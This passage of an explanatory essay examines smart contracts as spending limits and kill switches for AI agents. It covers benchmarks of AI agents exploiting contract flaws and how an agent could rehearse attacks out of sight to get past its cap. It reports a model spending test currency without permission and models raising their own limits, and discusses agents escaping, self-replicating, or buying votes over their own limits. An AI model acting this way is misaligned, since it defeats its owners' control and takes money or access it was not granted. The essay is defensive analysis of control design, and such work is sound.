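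Gans's alternative is to make lying unprofitable, since the buyer and the seller both know the truth. Suppose a good part costs the seller 10 dollars and is worth 30 to the buyer, while a bad one costs 5 and is worth nothing. The price is 15 dollars, and both sides put money into escrow. If the buyer reports a bad part, the seller has two options:

- The seller accepts the complaint, takes the part back, forgoes the price and pays the buyer 6 dollars in compensation.
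- The seller challenges the complaint. The buyer pays the seller a fine of 6 dollars and chooses between keeping the part for 10 dollars and returning it for 6 dollars in compensation. If the buyer returns it, the seller also pays 12 dollars to a third party.

If a buyer falsely complains about a good part, the seller will challenge the complaint. The buyer then does best by keeping the part, which leaves them with 30 − 10 − 6 = 14 dollars, compared with 15 for telling the truth. A buyer with a bad part would return it after a challenge, so challenging an honest complaint would cost the seller 12 dollars instead of 6. The seller therefore does best by sending a good part and earning 5 dollars.

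The contract only moves money according to the parties' choices, which it can do perfectly without examining the part. But the method requires both parties to know the facts, calculate correctly and have money in escrow. Gans cites experiments suggesting that people may avoid such arrangements because they fear losing money through a mistake. The method also doesn't protect bystanders, such as a cyclist knocked down by a delivery robot, because they have not agreed to any contract and have no deposit in it.

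### An agreement that no blockchain contract can enforce

Even with reliable evidence of an event, a contract may be unable to bring about the promised response. *The Limit of Blockchains* (Wang and Malluhi, 2019) takes its example from a 2011 interview in which Donald Trump suggested that he might release his tax returns when Barack Obama released his birth certificate. Under the paper's "Obama-Trump contract", Trump releases his returns as soon as Obama releases the certificate.

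If Obama publishes the certificate and an oracle reports it, the contract still cannot publish Trump's returns because it does not have them. If Trump had stored them there in advance, they would already have been public, and if he had encrypted them, somebody outside the chain would still have to release the key.

Wang and Malluhi state as a theorem that no blockchain can enforce this contract. Their argument builds on a result Cleve proved in 1986 about two computers that exchange messages to agree on a random bit, 0 or 1. If either computer may cheat, no procedure can guarantee the honest one an unbiased bit. Roughly, at some point one computer has more information about the likely result than the other, and it can stop if that result is unfavourable. Similarly, whoever receives the other's document first can keep their own.

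The result applies when at least half of the participants may cheat, so in a two-person agreement it applies if either person may cheat. A group of key holders could avoid the problem by storing both documents and releasing them together, but the parties would have to trust most of the group. A large deposit could make it expensive for Trump to break his promise, though he could still choose to forfeit it. Wang and Malluhi also accept that known cryptographic methods allow a weaker version of the contract.

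They see better prospects for contracts in which a measurable event triggers a payment, such as insurance that pays out after an earthquake of a certain magnitude. The payments to the rubbish-collecting robot fit this pattern.

### Hardware that refuses to run without permission

An engineer could answer most of these objections by building the actuator to work only with the chain's approval. Suppose a delivery robot's motor controller supplies power only while it has a valid permit, which lasts ten minutes. To renew the permit, the controller picks a random number, and the robot's software sends it to the contract in a transaction. If the robot still has permission, the contract records an approval that includes this number. The controller then checks the validators' signatures on the block and supplies power for another ten minutes. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old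 approval.

If the owner revokes permission, the robot stops within about ten minutes. It also stops if an attacker, or the AI that steers it, cuts the connection. The kill switch that Kilroy, Riley and Bhatta proposed lacks this protection. Manufacturers could in principle build the same check into AI chips, which would then stop running a model when its permit expired, whatever the chips' owner or the AI stood to gain by continuing.

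But people would have to trust several parties besides the contract. The manufacturer must not have left a maintenance code or an update channel that bypasses the check. Whoever has the robot must not tamper with the controller or connect the motor to another battery. If the controller is too simple to check the validators' signatures, it has to rely on a server that reports what the chain contains, and whose operator can then grant or refuse permits alone. The designer must also have found a safe way for the machine to stop, since a delivery robot can wait at the kerb but a drone that loses power falls. And if the network fails for longer than ten minutes, every robot in the fleet stops, including one taking medicine to a patient.

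The permit also controls only whether the robot runs, so a robot with a valid permit can still hit a pedestrian during the next ten minutes. A speed limiter in the controller would offer more protection against that, and it needs no blockchain. A company could also issue the permits from its own server, which would be cheaper and faster. A contract becomes more attractive when several owners share a fleet and none wants another to decide alone which robots may run. Even then, the permit binds only machines with this controller, so an AI agent that cannot get a permit can try to hire a robot without the controller.

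## Who can change, break or stop the contract

The daily cap, the deposit and the robot's permit all depend on the contract applying the rule its author intended, and continuing to apply it. A programmer's mistake can prevent this. So can an administrator with the power to replace the code, the company that issues the token, or the people who run the blockchain's nodes.

### Errors in the code

The nodes run a mistaken rule just as they run a correct one, and publishing the code does not ensure that users will spot the problem. Mik's *Smart Contracts* (2022) gives the example of a contract whose description promises a fixed monthly payment for a year, but whose code also sends 0.1 per cent of each payment to an anonymous account. Anyone can read the code, but most users cannot understand it, so they have to trust the description or pay an expert.

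*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 real attacks on contracts between 2020 and 2026, which earned the attackers about 1.1 billion dollars. The median attack earned 49,000 dollars and the mean was 2.1 million, so a few attacks account for most of the money. The mistakes that allow such attacks can be small. In March 2023 the token SafeMoon lost 8.6 million dollars because a function for destroying tokens did not check who was calling it. The payment function with the daily cap would have a similar flaw if the programmer left out its first line, which checks the caller.

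### How well AI models exploit the errors

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test they developed in a research programme with Anthropic. It uses 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent receives a contract's source code and has 60 minutes to work, only on a private copy of the blockchain. It passes if it ends with at least 0.1 more of the chain's currency than it started with.

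Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, for 550.1 million dollars in simulated money. Some of the models may have read about these attacks during training, so attacks that happened after the models' training data ended are a better test. Three models together exploited 19 of 34 contracts from these later attacks, or 56 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for models a year earlier. The three models took up to 4.6 million dollars, 92 per cent of it from two contracts.

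Xiao and colleagues also ran two models on copies of 2,849 recently deployed contracts without known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth 3,694 dollars. Running GPT-5, one of the models, on all the contracts cost 3,476 dollars, or 1.22 dollars per contract, slightly less than the flaws were worth. The researchers could not find a way to contact the developer of one flawed contract, and four days after the models discovered the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about 1,000 dollars.

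OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test based on 117 serious flaws from 40 code audits. Agents must find the flaws, repair them, or use them to take money on a private blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent at exploiting flaws, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives slightly different early figures and puts the best results at 45.6 per cent for detection and 41.5 per cent for repair.

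These scores probably overstate what the models could do on their own. OpenZeppelin (2026), a contract auditing firm, found that at least four of EVMbench's "high severity" flaws cannot be exploited in practice. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, note that about 36 of the 40 projects date from before August 2025, so the models may have seen the answers in training. They therefore tested the models on 22 attacks that took place after all of the models were released. The best agent detected 65 per cent of the flaws, but none of the agents' 110 attempts produced a profitable attack.

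Tests of whether AI agents can exploit smart contracts can easily give away the answers. The venture capital firm a16z crypto reports in *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* that an agent exploited 10 of 20 contracts, but it had looked up the real attackers' transactions. MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System* reports that the agent exploited only 2 of 20 once the researchers blocked access to those transactions, although it had found the flaw in every case where it failed. Written guidance raised the success rate to 70 per cent, but the researchers had derived the guidance from the same 20 attacks, so it also gave away some of the answers.

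In the test by Huang and colleagues, an agent running GPT-5.5 captured an average of 43.7 per cent of the original attacker's profit over 200 cases. It took 57.4 million simulated dollars at a cost of 2.39 dollars per case. This agent also had help, because the researchers told it which function was flawed and what kind of flaw to look for.

These results differ largely because of how much help the agents had and how old the attacks were. On fresh cases without hints, models from early 2026 found flaws far more reliably than they profited from them. But developers have released stronger models since, and scores had been rising quickly from one generation to the next. Anyone who writes a contract today should assume that a capable agent will be able to exploit a flaw it finds.

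### What this means for a contract that holds an AI

An agent under a spending cap has some advantages over an ordinary attacker. It already holds a key that the account accepts. It can also copy the contract and the chain's public records to an ordinary computer and rehearse an attack there. Rehearsals are unseen actions, so failed attempts do not warn the company. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

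1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

Twenty attempts at 2.39 dollars each would cost less than 50 dollars. In practice, attempts by one model are not independent, since it may overlook the same flaw every time, but the agent could also use a different model.

An agent that can break contracts will not necessarily try to, but there is some evidence that models disregard permissions on blockchains. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026) reports that a research model used somebody else's test currency to deploy a smart contract, one of seven incidents of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI disclosed. Test currency is meant to have no value. Spending it without permission does not require a flaw in a contract, so the incident is evidence about the model's conduct, not its ability to get past a cap.

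The company's cap takes about ten lines of code, so it has far fewer places for a mistake than the exchanges and lending services in these tests. The benchmarks also include only flawed contracts. When the agents searched 2,849 live contracts, they found a profitable flaw in fewer than one in a thousand. That low rate is reassuring for a short contract, but a real smart account contains much more code than the cap.

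However, the company can audit an unalterable contract only with the models available before deployment. The contract may have to withstand attacks using any model released while it holds money.

### Proofs and audits

Allen and colleagues point out that AI-assisted searches can show that a contract is insecure, by producing an attack, but cannot certify that it is secure. Formal verification can do this for a stated property. It proves mathematically that the property holds for every possible input and every order of calls. For the daily cap, the property might be that the variable "spent" never exceeds 100. The proof goes through the payment function step by step:

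1. At deployment, "spent" is 0.
2. Suppose it is at most 100 before a call. On a new day the function resets it to 0, and otherwise it leaves it alone.
3. The function reverts unless "spent" plus the new amount is at most 100. If the payment goes through, this sum becomes the new value of "spent". If it reverts, the old value returns.
4. "Spent" is therefore at most 100 after every call.

If the proof is correct and no other function can change "spent", even the most capable AI cannot find a sequence of payments that breaks this property. The proof is therefore a much better defence than a search that found no such sequence.

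The company may still have chosen the wrong property to prove. For example, spending 100 dollars just before midnight and another 100 just after does not violate the property. The proof also depends on assumptions about everything around the function. Mik notes that the compiler, the program that translates source code into the instructions nodes run, can introduce errors, and that a sound contract may behave unexpectedly when it calls a faulty or malicious one. A company that wants a provable limit should keep the contract short and have it call as few other contracts as possible.

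AI can also help developers find mistakes before attackers do. Peng and colleagues recommend it as a first filter for human auditors. All or nearly all of their agents detected six of the 22 recent flaws, so a cheap scan would have been worthwhile in those cases. But the best agent found only 47.5 per cent of the flaws in EVMbench, and human auditors can supply knowledge of what a particular contract is supposed to do.

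Repairing a contract is harder. Huang and colleagues accepted a patch only if it stopped the original attack and still let earlier legitimate transactions through. With GPT-5.5, the agent's patches stopped the attack in 47.9 per cent of cases but met both conditions in only 23.4 per cent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 98.9 and 1.1 per cent, so nearly all its patches stopped the attack but also blocked legitimate transactions.

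### People who can replace the code

A deployed contract can be patched only if somebody has the power to install the patch. Developers usually provide for this with a proxy, a contract that holds the money and records and stores the address of a separate contract containing the code. When the agent requests a payment, the proxy runs that code on its own records. To change the rule, an administrator deploys a new code contract and replaces the stored address. The proxy keeps its own address and balance, so the agent may not notice the change until a payment reverts.

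Of the 541 attacks that Huang and colleagues collected, 153, or 28 per cent, involved proxies. The sample includes only contracts that attackers exploited, so the share among all contracts may be higher or lower. The figure also does not count contracts whose code is fixed but whose owner can change a setting, such as the size of the cap.

Anyone who can correct a mistake in a contract can also remove a safeguard from it. Mik points out that somebody must decide who may make upgrades, and that a contract people can modify loses its main promised benefit, immunity to interference. A thief with the administrator's private key could replace the company's cap with code that transfers the entire balance. The AI agent could do the same if it obtained the key or persuaded the person who holds it, just as many models raised their own limits when they could reach the channel for approving changes.

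Customers can usually find out from the chain who can change the cap, but this may take some work, because a proxy's administrator may be another contract, which may have its own administrator.

### Issuers who can freeze tokens

Even if nobody can alter the smart account, the company that issues the token can often stop payments. If the token contract includes a list of blocked addresses, it can block transfers from any account on the list, even if the smart account has approved them. Allen and colleagues report that Circle and Tether, which issue the dollar-pegged tokens USDC and USDT, can and do freeze tokens when authorities request it under sanctions.

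x402 payments are usually made in tokens such as USDC, which their issuers can freeze. A freeze could therefore be an effective way to stop an agent that has escaped its owner's control from spending. The issuer would need to know the agent's address and act before the agent exchanged its tokens for ether or another currency without an issuer. The issuer could also freeze the wrong account, and a company's contract could not prevent or undo that. If a company promises customers an automatic payout in USDC, Circle, which issues USDC, can block it.

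### The DAO

In 2016, the people who run Ethereum reversed a theft that no administrator had the power to undo. The DAO was an investment fund made of smart contracts, whose members were to vote on which projects to finance. In June, an attacker took ether worth more than 60 million dollars, according to Mik, by exploiting an error in the withdrawal code, which the contracts executed exactly as written.

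The DAO's code kept the stolen ether in a separate contract for several weeks before the attacker could withdraw it. Meanwhile, Ethereum's developers prepared new software for the nodes. On 20 July 2016, this software moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the change. A minority rejected it as a breach of the principle that code is final, and continued the old chain, without the reversal, as Ethereum Classic.

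The case shows that a contract stays fixed only as long as the people running the network choose to apply its code. The company has little hope of recovering a payment of 40 dollars, or even 40,000, in this way, because thousands of strangers would have to agree to run new software for its sake. The rescue also took more than a month and depended on a withdrawal delay that happened to be in The DAO's code. Without that delay, the attacker might have sold the ether to people who had nothing to do with the theft, and taking it from them would have been much harder to justify.

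### Rules that nobody can correct

A contract without an administrator has no administrator key to steal, but the people who wrote it can't change it either. Mik observes that a contract that looks attractive in June may make no sense in October. The contract may keep paying far more than the market price, or admit people to a building after new safety rules have closed it. This can happen even when the code has no errors, because the people who wrote it did not foresee the change.

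Suppose the company approves five suppliers on an allowlist that no one can change, and criminals then take over one supplier's account. The company cannot remove that address, so the contract still allows payments to it of up to 100 dollars a day. If another supplier loses its private key and moves to a new address, the company cannot pay it there. The company could abandon the contract and set up a new one, but only if the old one lets it withdraw the remaining money. Mik mentions contracts with errors that lock up ether indefinitely.

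Long-lived limits on AI systems would be especially hard to write. A rule from 2026 might name models, tools or payment systems that no longer exist in 2030, and miss newer, more dangerous ones. Algithami recommends simulation and human oversight before an agent acts on a blockchain, and the same precautions are sensible before deploying a rule for that agent.

### Agents that nobody can stop

Allen and colleagues warn that a contract's resistance to interference, which makes it attractive as a safeguard, could also help an AI system evade control. They define unstoppable autonomous agents as agents that nobody can shut down and that may have access to cryptocurrency and social media accounts. Someone might release such an agent on purpose, or an agent built to provide a service might escape and copy itself to other computers.

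Earlier studies in the survey suggest that models had some of the skills needed to replicate themselves elsewhere. In one, models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In another, they could rent computers and write self-spreading programs but could not fully replicate on outside machines, partly because they struggled with identity checks. These results are a poor guide to current models, since the survey cites an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months.

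Regulators and prosecutors may have no one to act against if an AI agent holds its own keys and no human directs its payments. Allen and colleagues explain that US financial rules apply mainly to businesses that exchange or transmit money for others, and prosecutors in cryptocurrency cases have looked for a person who operates the service. For such an agent, it is unclear who the operator is.

The survey also describes rogue smart contracts, which offer a reward for a crime, such as vandalising the Washington Monument. Until recently, it was hard to confirm to such a contract that somebody had committed the crime, because news reports do not come in a fixed format. A language model can read the reports and send the contract the result, so an AI judge could make criminal bounties more practical as well as making deposits more useful.

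Because the contract relies on an AI model as its judge, the authorities and AI companies can intervene. If the model refuses to answer, the contract does not pay. Allen and colleagues suggest showing the model the contract's code along with the question, since a question about a news report may look harmless by itself. Investigators can also trace payments and block tainted funds. But the model may misjudge a request, and criminals could set up their own reporting service without such checks.

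### What a wallet gives an agent

Allen and colleagues say a program has "execution autonomy" if nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. A smart contract may have this to a large degree, but an agent on an ordinary server does not, even if it has a wallet. An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on its own perception and learning, and a wallet does not make it any more intelligent. Allen and colleagues therefore argue that companies selling wallets for AI agents confuse several things when they advertise, as they often do, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it can then earn and spend money to keep itself running.

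The wallet lets the agent pay without waiting for a person to approve each transaction, as a bank's software also could. The company can still switch off the server that runs the agent. The wallet would help make the agent unstoppable only if the agent could also run on machines that the company does not control.

Switching off the server does not undo what the agent has already set up on the chain. If the agent approved a 500-dollar allowance for another address, that address can still withdraw the money after the agent has stopped. The company has to cancel such permissions separately, if the contract allows it.

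### Who may pause, amend or revoke

Somebody therefore has to decide who can pause a contract's payments, amend its rules or revoke the agent's permission. The table compares four ways of assigning these powers.

| Who has the power | Main advantage | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No thief, agent or manager can loosen the rule | Errors stay, and a misused permission cannot be withdrawn |
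| One owner | Can act within minutes | One stolen key, or one dishonest or deceived person, removes the limit |
| Several signers, with a delay | A single stolen key is not enough, and users have time to object or leave | Slow in an emergency; signers may collude or lose their keys |
| A token vote | Many people can take part in public | Wealthy holders dominate, votes are for sale, and few people turn out |

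When a change needs several signers, requiring more signatures makes it harder for a thief to change the contract but more likely that lost keys will block legitimate changes. If a change needs three of five signatures, losing three keys makes the rule permanent. Five keys stored on the same server offer hardly more protection than one. A delay before changes take effect helps only if somebody watches for proposed changes and can cancel them or withdraw money in time.

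The company can set different rules for revoking the agent's key, pausing payments and raising the spending cap. If revoking the key took seven days, an attacker could spend up to 800 dollars under a rolling cap of 100 dollars a day. It is safer to let any one signer revoke the key or pause payments immediately, and to require three signatures and a week's delay to raise the cap. A thief with one signer's key could still disrupt the business by repeatedly pausing payments, so the contract might limit a single signer's pause to three days and require two other signers to agree to a longer one.

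Token votes have worse problems. Allen and colleagues report low participation, and most communities count votes by tokens, as UMA does. If holders of 5 per cent of the tokens vote, just over 2.5 per cent is enough to win. Some communities count the square root of each holding, so someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes. But a holder who divides those tokens among 100 addresses gets 10 votes at each, or 1,000 in total. Preventing this requires identity checks, which conflict with the anonymity many blockchain users want. Without such checks, an AI agent with enough money could also buy tokens and vote on its own limits.

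Many communities that govern by vote also have a security council, a small group of signers who can overturn a result they suspect of fraud. This protects against anyone who buys a majority of the votes, but users have to trust the council.

A company that wants nobody to be able to change the rule can at least set an end date. The contract could refuse all payments by the agent after 90 days and let anyone trigger the return of the remaining money to the company. A mistake would then last at most 90 days, provided the programmer entered the return address correctly.
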